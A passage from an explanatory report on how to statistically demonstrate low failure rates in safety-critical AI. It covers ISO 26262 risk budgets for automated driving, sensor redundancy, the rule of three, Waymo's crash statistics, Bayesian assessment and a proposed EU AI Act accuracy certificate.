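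This is the basic conversion again, with the scenario as the demand and the hazardous behaviour as the system's failure. The last two factors determine how many failures hurt someone.

Suppose the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. The hazardous behaviour is to carry on down the middle of the lane. In the authors' invented figures, this happens once every 50 hours of operation (2 × 10⁻² per hour), a car that does not react always hits the obstacle, and one collision in ten is fatal. A system that never reacted would cause 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours. The authors allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate for all scenarios together. The permitted probability of hazardous behaviour is therefore

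> 10⁻⁹ / (2 × 10⁻² × 1.0 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in two million encounters.

Some scenarios need no such limit. The authors estimate that a tree falls into the gap between the car and the one ahead 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts and a tenth of the collisions cause severe injury, this adds only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, or 0.4% of the human rate, so they accept the risk. If the permitted failure rate for automatic lane changes turned out to be lower than the planned sensors could plausibly achieve, the authors would advise leaving the feature out.

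Following a truck, unlike encountering a blocked lane, goes on for minutes, and the system can fail at any moment. The first two factors therefore become the share of driving time spent in the scenario and the number of hazardous behaviours per hour within it. If a car spends 20% of its driving time behind trucks, half of its braking failures there lead to a collision and a tenth of those collisions are fatal, the same budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving allows 10⁻⁷ braking failures per hour behind trucks. This limit can't be compared directly with the 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the blocked lane, which is per encounter rather than per hour.

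### How ISO 26262 grades the same factors

ISO 26262 is the carmakers' standard for functional safety, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It uses nearly the same factors but sorts them into classes instead of multiplying them. For the blocked lane, the authors map them as follows.

| Factor in the formula | Value in the example | Class in ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
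| Scenario rate (or share of driving time) | 2 × 10⁻² per hour | Exposure E2, low |
| Probability of collision | 1.0 | Controllability C3, the hardest to control |
| Probability of injury | 0.1, fatal | Severity S3, the most severe |
| Permitted probability of hazardous behaviour | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter | None |

A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Here the result is ASIL B. The level determines how rigorously developers must work. For the software that counts the sensors' votes, the work at ASIL B includes automated analysis of the code and tests that run every line and branch.

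The controllability class changes at Level 3. The authors suggest that a Level 2 lane-keeping system might acceptably fail once every 1,000 hours, because the driver will usually correct it. A Level 3 driver who is answering e-mail can't be expected to do that, so the system has to meet the failure-rate limit almost entirely on its own.

ISO 26262 does not require the permitted failure probability itself, and the ASIL can be less strict than the arithmetic suggests. In the example, multiplying 2 × 10⁻² encounters per hour by a permitted failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gives 10⁻⁸ hazardous behaviours per hour. The authors cite that rate as the limit for random hardware failures at ASIL D, two levels above the ASIL given in the table. Part of the gap comes from the example's strict budget, which allows 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single scenario, whereas the authors estimate that the tables imply a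 tolerable risk of about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

They also see a deeper mismatch between the tables and positive risk balance. The tables imply the same risk for every product, while human drivers do better on some roads than on others. More hours of use per year can raise the ASIL but don't affect a per-hour comparison. The tables also treat each hazard separately, but a comparison with human drivers depends on the total risk from all hazards. The authors would like a revised standard to state the tolerable risk separately and tie each ASIL to a failure probability, as IEC 61508 does with its SILs.

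### Two sensors out of three

Testing the whole system against a limit of one failure in two million encounters would take about two million failure-free encounters, far more than anyone could stage on a test track. The authors instead propose three separate detection channels, based on camera, radar and lidar, with neural networks trained on independent data. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request it, so a single channel can neither prevent a necessary stop nor cause a needless one.

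Suppose the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 representative encounters. The authors estimate each sensor's miss probability as

> (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

which is the average of a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It avoids the conclusion that a sensor with no misses in the test will never miss. The three estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, or roughly 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same obstacle is

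> *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

A developer testing the system as a whole would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to get the same estimate. Testing the sensors separately takes about a hundredth of the data.

This is an average estimate, not an upper confidence bound. Using the 95% upper bound for each sensor in the same formula gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Even the average estimate is 22 times the limit for the blocked lane. With the paper's estimate, about 2,450 encounters in which no sensor missed would be enough to reach 5 × 10⁻⁷, still far fewer than two million.

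(Anyone reusing the example should work from the fractions. A later passage prints the three estimates as 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times too low. With those values the system would appear to meet the limit comfortably.)

### When one condition defeats two sensors

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which the authors assume only for a first analysis. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, some condition makes two sensors fail together. The failure probability then rises by 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the earlier figure. Each sensor's own miss rate rises by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a test of this size. The test would probably not reveal the condition either, because it has only about a 10% chance of occurring in 1,000 encounters.

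Such joint failures would have to occur in fewer than one encounter in two million to meet the limit for the blocked lane. Showing this by direct testing takes as many encounters as testing the whole system. Testing the sensors separately therefore saves data only to the extent that engineers have other reasons to believe the sensors fail independently, much as with successive images of a runway sign.

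Those grounds are better here than for twelve frames from one camera, because radar, lidar and cameras work on different physical principles. But the authors mention that radar and lidar can both struggle to separate a stationary object from its background, which is the situation in the blocked lane. Common causes of failure also extend beyond the sensors. Rain can shorten the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthen the distance it needs to stop.

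Engineers can measure how each sensor performs under a suspected common cause and calculate the joint failure probability separately for each condition. Data from ordinary encounters would then not hide how the sensors perform when that cause is present. This works only for causes the engineers have thought of. General models of dependent failure exist, but the paper points out that rare failures provide little data for setting the models' parameters.

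Redundancy can remain useful even when the same influence affects both sensors. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models two redundant sensors with invented but plausible data. Heavy traffic hides objects from one sensor and directly impairs the other. A conventional fault tree assumes that its basic causes are independent, so the paper uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The paper's tables imply that the shared influence of traffic raises the probability of a double miss by only about 6%, because the first sensor's miss rate hardly changes with traffic, although the second's is eight times as high in heavy traffic as in light traffic. A common cause has to impair both sensors badly to undo the benefit of redundancy.

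### What the car standards leave to the developer

Werling and colleagues developed a framework because they found that existing standards could not be used to validate a Level 3 system. ISO 26262 takes the intended behaviour as given and addresses departures from it. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at speed does not count as a malfunction. The standard also calls for developers to resolve every error they identify, which is unrealistic for a perception system that will always miss something.

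ISO 21448 covers that second problem, called functional insufficiency, in which a system with no fault causes harm because it does not perform well enough. For Level 3 and above, the standard suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk target down into performance that developers can verify for each component. The paper's main criticism is that the standard "stays vague on how to accomplish that" and only mentions the statistical methods involved.

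They argue that ISO/PAS 8800, the newer specification for AI in road vehicles, does not fill the gap because it assumes that someone has already derived the component's targets. The text of the specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), largely supports this. It places hazard and risk analysis outside its scope and assigns it to vehicle-level work under the other standards. It also states that AI applications vary too much, and change too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. This division of labour is reasonable, but it works only if the vehicle-level standards supply numerical targets.

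*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by BSI, follows a stop-sign detector from safety requirements to verification. An analysis under ISO 26262 determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, but the example never states that number, how many signs the car will meet, or how many frames it needs to confirm one. The next figure it gives is a requirement to detect and correctly locate the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

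As with the runway signs, that figure is consistent with very different failure rates. A car that encounters 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles may miss none if the missed frames are scattered evenly, but it misses five if the detector fails on one sign in 20 in every frame and never fails on the rest.

Hawkins then combines this requirement with others on false detections and position into a single benchmark threshold, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how closely its boxes fit the signs. He says developers must justify the threshold against all the requirements, but he shows no calculation that leads to 0.90. The verification images also include extra examples of extreme or difficult conditions, so the score does not estimate performance on an ordinary drive. The example is a useful illustration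 of the development process, but it leaves out the steps between the safety target and the benchmark score, which supports Werling and colleagues' complaint.

### Simulating the encounter

They fill the gap by modelling the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle and calculating the consequences. This is more detailed than the two-out-of-three formula, which treats every detection as either a success or a failure, because it accounts for late detections that still help. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres from the obstacle, it slows to about 30 km/h before impact. If it had been travelling at 40 km/h, it would have stopped in time.

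They build a Bayesian network for each scenario. The network for the blocked lane includes the obstructing vehicle's type and position, the car's own speed, the three detection distances and the braking error. The traffic data come from customers' cars, the sensor data from staged encounters on a test track, and the injury probabilities from accident research. Before fitting the model, engineers run designed experiments to find which conditions affect each sensor. They vary several conditions together because testing one at a time can miss effects that appear only when conditions combine.

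A computer then draws 100,000 random encounters from the network. For each one, it calculates when the second sensor requests braking, how fast the car is going if it hits the obstacle and how likely a severe or fatal injury is. In the example, the average probability of such an injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Multiplied by 2 × 10⁻² encounters per hour, this gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. The simulation's margin of error is about a fifth of the result, but it covers only the randomness of the draws. Wrong assumptions in the network could shift the result by much more.

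Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the risk, shows that the car's speed contributes most and that better braking control would make little difference. Speed is a common cause because all three sensors detect the obstacle later when the car is moving faster. The car also needs more room to stop at higher speeds.

The paper's solution is to limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane, because vehicles block the car's lane when that traffic is congested. The limit is set to bring the risk within budget. The sensors could instead react sooner by not waiting to confirm a detection, but the car would then brake unnecessarily more often. A lower speed limit for the whole system would make it available too rarely. Limiting the speed difference leaves the networks that detect the obstacle unchanged, so a benchmark of those networks on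 a fixed set of images would show no improvement.

### Software faults and missed scenarios

The simulation leaves out ordinary programming errors. The authors see no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically, so they rely on the development methods that ISO 26262 prescribes for each ASIL. Based on experience, they consider the remaining probability of a fault acceptable, but they do not add it to the simulated risk. In the blocked-lane example, they assume that the safety checks and the voting software always work as specified because both are simple.

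That assumption may matter more than the sensors. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) simulates failures in perception and in the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond, including its safety monitors. The probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours is about 0.1% with a perfect policy and perception that initially overlooks one hazard in 1,000, but 1.2% with perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

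They conclude that the driving policy dominates, but this depends on the values they chose. One input is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate over time, so the two can't be compared directly. Their treatment of unknown inputs is more widely useful. When they can't measure a parameter, they try a range of values to find where the accident risk becomes unacceptable. BMW's engineers could do the same for software faults, which would at least show how rare those faults must be for the car to stay within its budget.

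Scenarios that nobody has listed are harder to deal with because the calculation leaves them out. Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list, and traffic may change after release, partly because of automated cars themselves. Their answer is to monitor the cars in use. For example, a team could review every automatic stop that follows an unanswered takeover request and switch the system off on stretches of road where these stops cluster unexpectedly. They report that Personal Pilot L3 is operating within expected norms but publish no real-world injury rate to compare with the prediction.

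## Road testing of self-driving cars: how much evidence a low failure rate needs

BMW's prediction of injuries depends on a model of traffic, sensors and braking. Counting injuries on the road doesn't require a model, but it takes a lot of driving, and more for safer systems. A simple rule gives the minimum amount of testing needed for any failure rate, and it applies to benchmark items as well as miles.

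### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, independently of the other demands. The probability that it gets through *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

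> *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model that answers all 1,000 items of a benchmark correctly may therefore have an error rate of 0.3%, even if the items are a random sample of real use. If every error were dangerous, that rate would meet SIL 2 in the per-demand column of IEC 61508. SIL 4 would require a perfect score on at least 30,000 items. For aviation's ceiling of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

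Each failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula, to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. A model with one error in 1,000 items therefore has an upper bound of 0.47% on its failure rate.

### Miles needed to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, made this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

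A developer who wants to show that the car is better than human drivers usually needs far more miles. If the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, the developer needs 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The table gives the miles needed for three kinds of event, all at 95% confidence.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
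|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before a car goes on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

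*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The error is small for a 20% improvement, because about 99 people would die during the 11 billion miles, and the approximation works well for counts that large. But the objection is right for large improvements. If a car had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the RAND formula would give only 177 million miles. That is less than the 275 million needed for a car with no deaths, a figure that doesn't use the normal distribution. An exact calculation for the 80% improvement gives about 580 million miles.

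### The record of a driverless fleet

The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
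|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The record is easily large enough to draw conclusions about injuries in general. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The human figure is adjusted for Waymo's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

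The record is also large enough to show a lower rate of serious injuries and deaths taken together. The published figures imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Replacing 3 with 7.8 in the formula gives an upper bound of 0.029 per million miles, still 87% below the human rate. The record for a single city can be too small. Waymo reports a 100% reduction for Atlanta, where its cars had no serious crash in 8.6 million miles, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate there of 0.22. The Atlanta record therefore doesn't yet show that Waymo is safer on this measure.

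Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it publishes no separate count of them. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. The fleet was less than four million miles short of their 275-million-mile threshold, and Waymo says it drives more than four million miles a week. But that threshold applies only if nobody has died, and it rises to 435 million miles after one death. The national rate also includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is a poor match for cars on city streets.

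Detecting an 80% reduction in deaths would take 580 million miles of driving. The fleet covered about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, based on the earlier total that Waymo published. At that pace, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Detecting a 20% reduction would take more than 50 years.

Independent researchers have reached similar results for less serious crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Axios'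 *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but that in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had a slightly higher crash rate than people.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of that comparison. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. They also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo responds to the second point that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This answer is convincing, but the record contains no evidence that makes up for the missing freeway driving.

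### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Even this fleet's record is far too small to test against aviation's strictest target. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. A type of failure that never occurred in that time could still have a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 280 times the ceiling for a catastrophic failure.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, described this problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They assumed a maximum failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

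Such targets are more reasonable than they look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser limit for each would add up to a much higher risk for the whole aircraft.

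Extrapolating from bugs already fixed can still leave developers with an impractical amount of testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate by fitting a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each repair. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an experiment with six programs. For the first program, the curve reached the required rate only after 23 bugs had been fixed, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

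Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that, after 40 failures, had been tested for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the total test time was 70 times the estimated mean. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

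The one favourable case is a system that people seldom use but that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching the same target would take 1.3 years of testing. An AI model that answers occasional questions is closer to this case than a flight controller is. But 1.3 years of testing at that speed requires about 400 million inputs, and somebody has to establish the right answer to each.

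In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and still stand by its message. They say the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and they reject the common reading that their paper set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. Faster computers have made long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the method of judging the answers can be trusted.

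### Starting from a prior belief

A developer usually knows something about a car before road testing begins. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the updated distribution depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and hardly anyone has evidence to support every part of that shape.

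*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate, which is above zero because any car can have a burst tyre. Infinitely many priors satisfy these conditions, and the method uses the one that least supports the developer's claim.

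For a test without deaths, this worst-case prior has only two possible values. It places the whole probability θ at the goal itself, the least safe rate that still meets it. It places the rest just above *p*, the rate the developer wants to rule out, because cars that are only slightly too dangerous are the most likely to pass the test. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is at most *p* is

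> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

> *n* ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human death rate and the goal to one hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. The two methods give the same mileage when prior confidence is about 50%.

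At 95%, the formula requires no driving, because the assessor already has the confidence that the test was meant to provide. The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior belief, which is a strong one. The assessor must be 90% sure, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but they concede that supporting such strong beliefs needs further research. The method also never supports a claim that the car is safer than the goal, however long the car drives without a death.

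After a single death, prior confidence increases the required mileage instead of reducing it. The worst-case prior then moves the probability θ from the goal down to the floor, which the example sets at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the possibility that the car meets the goal. With the same 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to show that the car is no worse than human drivers, compared with 435 million under the rule for a test with one failure. Much of the extra mileage from this cautious approach comes from the floor, a number that nobody can measure.

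### When the software changes

These calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. Waymo's total combines miles driven with many software releases, and a new release could be better or worse than the average of the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do.

Zhao and colleagues estimate how much old evidence counts after an update. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million further miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

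Extra evidence could make things worse because the assessor started with a 90% belief that the old version met the goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. An assessor who had equally strong direct evidence about the new version could start again with 69 million miles. Waymo drives four million miles a week, so it needs about five weeks to drive 19 million miles and ten months to drive 170 million. Frequent updates could therefore keep any one version from completing its test.

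Developers often report disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver takes over from the system. The disengagement rate tends to fall over the years, but Zhao and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of safety. Test drivers sometimes intervene without need and sometimes miss a danger, and they may become less alert as the system improves. A falling trend can also include updates that made the car worse, and the car's current safety depends on the latest update.

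Waymo tests each software release against acceptance criteria before approving it, and does not use its crash record for this decision. It uses the crash record afterward to check whether the approval process works. The record is therefore better evidence about the process than about the version now on the road. This use is reasonable as long as the process stays much the same.

### Testing by operational profile

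Driving in a new city can invalidate old evidence, just as new software can, and Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for both. Miles driven in Phoenix provide little evidence of how safely a car drives in snow. The test has to match the operational profile, meaning that each kind of situation comes up as often in the test as it will in use.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build this into a reliability model for classifiers. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often real inputs fall into each cell and how often the classifier errs there, then add up the products:

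> probability of error per input = Σ (probability of the cell in use × error rate within the cell)

The cells are small enough that all inputs in one cell should have the same right answer. Testers can therefore vary a known example slightly and count the wrong answers without labelling each variation by hand. An ordinary accuracy test checks only the example itself, while many robustness tests search for any variation that makes the model answer wrongly, even if that variation is unlikely in use.

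A hypothetical car with three broad cells shows why the weights matter.

| Situation | Share of encounters | Error rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rain at night | 9.9% | 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Police officer directing traffic | 0.1% | 10⁻² | 10 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ errors per encounter, and nearly half of it comes from 0.1% of encounters. A test with equal numbers from each row would give an error rate of 3.4 × 10⁻³, which is 160 times too high. A test only in clear daylight would give a rate 20 times too low. If police officers directed traffic twice as often as the developer assumed, the true rate would rise by almost half.

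Real systems need far more than three cells. Camera images vary in so many ways that testers can't test every cell and have to sample them. The frequencies of rare cells are also hard to estimate because few real examples exist.

Waymo uses a coarse version of the same weighting for its human benchmark. It divides each city into small areas and weights each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, since dense districts tend to have more crashes. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because its figures for how much people drive in each area are annual averages.

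### Simulating rare failures

Once testers know how often each situation occurs, they no longer have to test situations in those proportions. They can simulate the dangerous ones far more often and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Each failure counts with a weight equal to the real probability of the situation divided by its probability in the tests:

> failure rate ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ (real probability / test probability), summed over the tests that end in failure

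Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one encounter in a million, and a developer simulates 10,000 encounters with a cut-in in half of them. Each crash in a cut-in then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the car crashes in 50 of the 5,000 cut-ins and in none of the other encounters, the estimated rate is 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/10,000, or one crash in 100 million encounters. Without importance sampling, it would take about five billion encounters to observe 50 such crashes.

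This saving depends on a correct model of the world. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. Nor will it reveal that simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones, or that simulated sensors work better in the rain than real ones. If the car mostly fails in situations that the tests seldom include, the estimate will usually be too low, but a single failure with a very large weight can make it far too high.

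Waymo used a related shortcut to study deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in the drivers' place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results support the expectation that Waymo's cars will cause fewer deaths. But all the simulations began with crashes that human drivers had caused, so they can't show how often an automated car would cause a fatal crash that a human driver would not.

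## A proposed certificate for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

The runway-sign detector and the self-driving cars had a numerical target, either a regulator's ceiling or the record of human drivers. The European Union's AI Act also covers systems that have neither, such as software that ranks job applicants or checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. The Act requires these systems to be accurate enough but doesn't set a threshold. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026), of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose that an authority set an acceptable failure rate and that a statistical test check whether a system meets it. The case for a public target is good, but the test can't verify the very low failure rates they have in mind.

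### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that "accuracy" here means how well a system performs its intended task, not its share of right answers. The Act doesn't set a minimum level or specify a metric. Developers choose and justify their own metrics, and report the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases they also assess their own compliance.

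These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes education and law enforcement, must now comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

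One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. These are voluntary, but a developer who follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies writing them took an exceptional measure to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists the standard on quality management as published. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May.

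The accuracy standard is further behind. The standards bodies had planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document, prEN 18229-2, but accuracy now has its own, prEN 18229-4. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists 4 August 2026 as the project's start date. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, the new standard will not be specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to contain limits for particular uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to prescribe procedures and leave the hard choices to developers.

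### How the metric decides which errors count

The first of those choices is the metric. Accuracy, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. A developer who considers the missed cancer worse can multiply it by a weight, *U*. The hypothetical tumour detector in the first section missed 10 of 100 tumours and raised 180 false alarms, while a detector that never flags anything misses all 100 and raises none. Their weighted errors are

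> 10*U* + 180 for the working detector, and 100*U* for the one that never flags

With *U* = 1, as in plain accuracy, the useless detector scores better, with 100 errors to the working detector's 190. The working detector scores better once a missed tumour counts more than twice as much as a false alarm. Someone has to choose *U*, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such weight is controversial, because it assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service.

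Combined scores make this choice harder to see. The F-score, for example, merges precision and recall, and its weighting parameter acts non-linearly, so an auditor can't easily tell how much each kind of error counted. Reporting precision and recall separately is clearer, but the developer then needs a threshold for each.

The right threshold depends on what the system replaces. A skin cancer app that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate and still help. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds can't work across all high-risk uses, and they want developers to document their reasoning for others to examine.

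### The two-stage certificate

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposed procedure, a public authority, rather than the developer, sets an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, which is the range of variations, such as sensor noise or different phrasing, within which the system must behave consistently. In the second stage, a statistical test calculates an upper bound on the failure probability in that domain, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than the acceptable value. The test needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outside body can repeat it without seeing the model's internals. Developers would have to renew the certificate after every material update.

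The test uses two existing tools. Levy and Katz (2021) introduced the first in *RoMA*, which stands for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It measures how reliably a network handles small random changes to one input:

1. The tester generates random variations of the input, usually 1,000, none of which changes any value by more than a set amount.
2. The network classifies each variation, and the tester records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class.
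3. The tester checks whether these confidences follow a normal distribution. If they don't, a mathematical transformation called Box-Cox may bring them close to one. If that fails too, the method gives no result.
4. The tester uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the wrong-class confidence would exceed a chosen threshold.

Levy and Katz use the curve because failures may be too rare to count directly. In one example, they made 10,000 variations of an image. The wrong-class confidence averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. Their threshold of 60% is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 4% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the image gets a robustness score of about 96%.

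That score depends heavily on the threshold. The network's confidences add up to 100%, so a wrong class with more than 50% always wins. By the same fitted curve, this happens in about half of the variations. The network misclassifies at least half of them, yet the method counts only 4% as failures. Levy and Katz's reason for ignoring the rest is that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. This is reasonable if the system does issue such warnings and someone can act on them. But raising the threshold to 70% would cut the failure rate to about 0.03% without any change to the network, and the authority in Levy and Perl's first stage does not set this threshold. (They use the symbol δ for both the confidence threshold and the acceptable failure probability, which makes the omission easy to overlook.)

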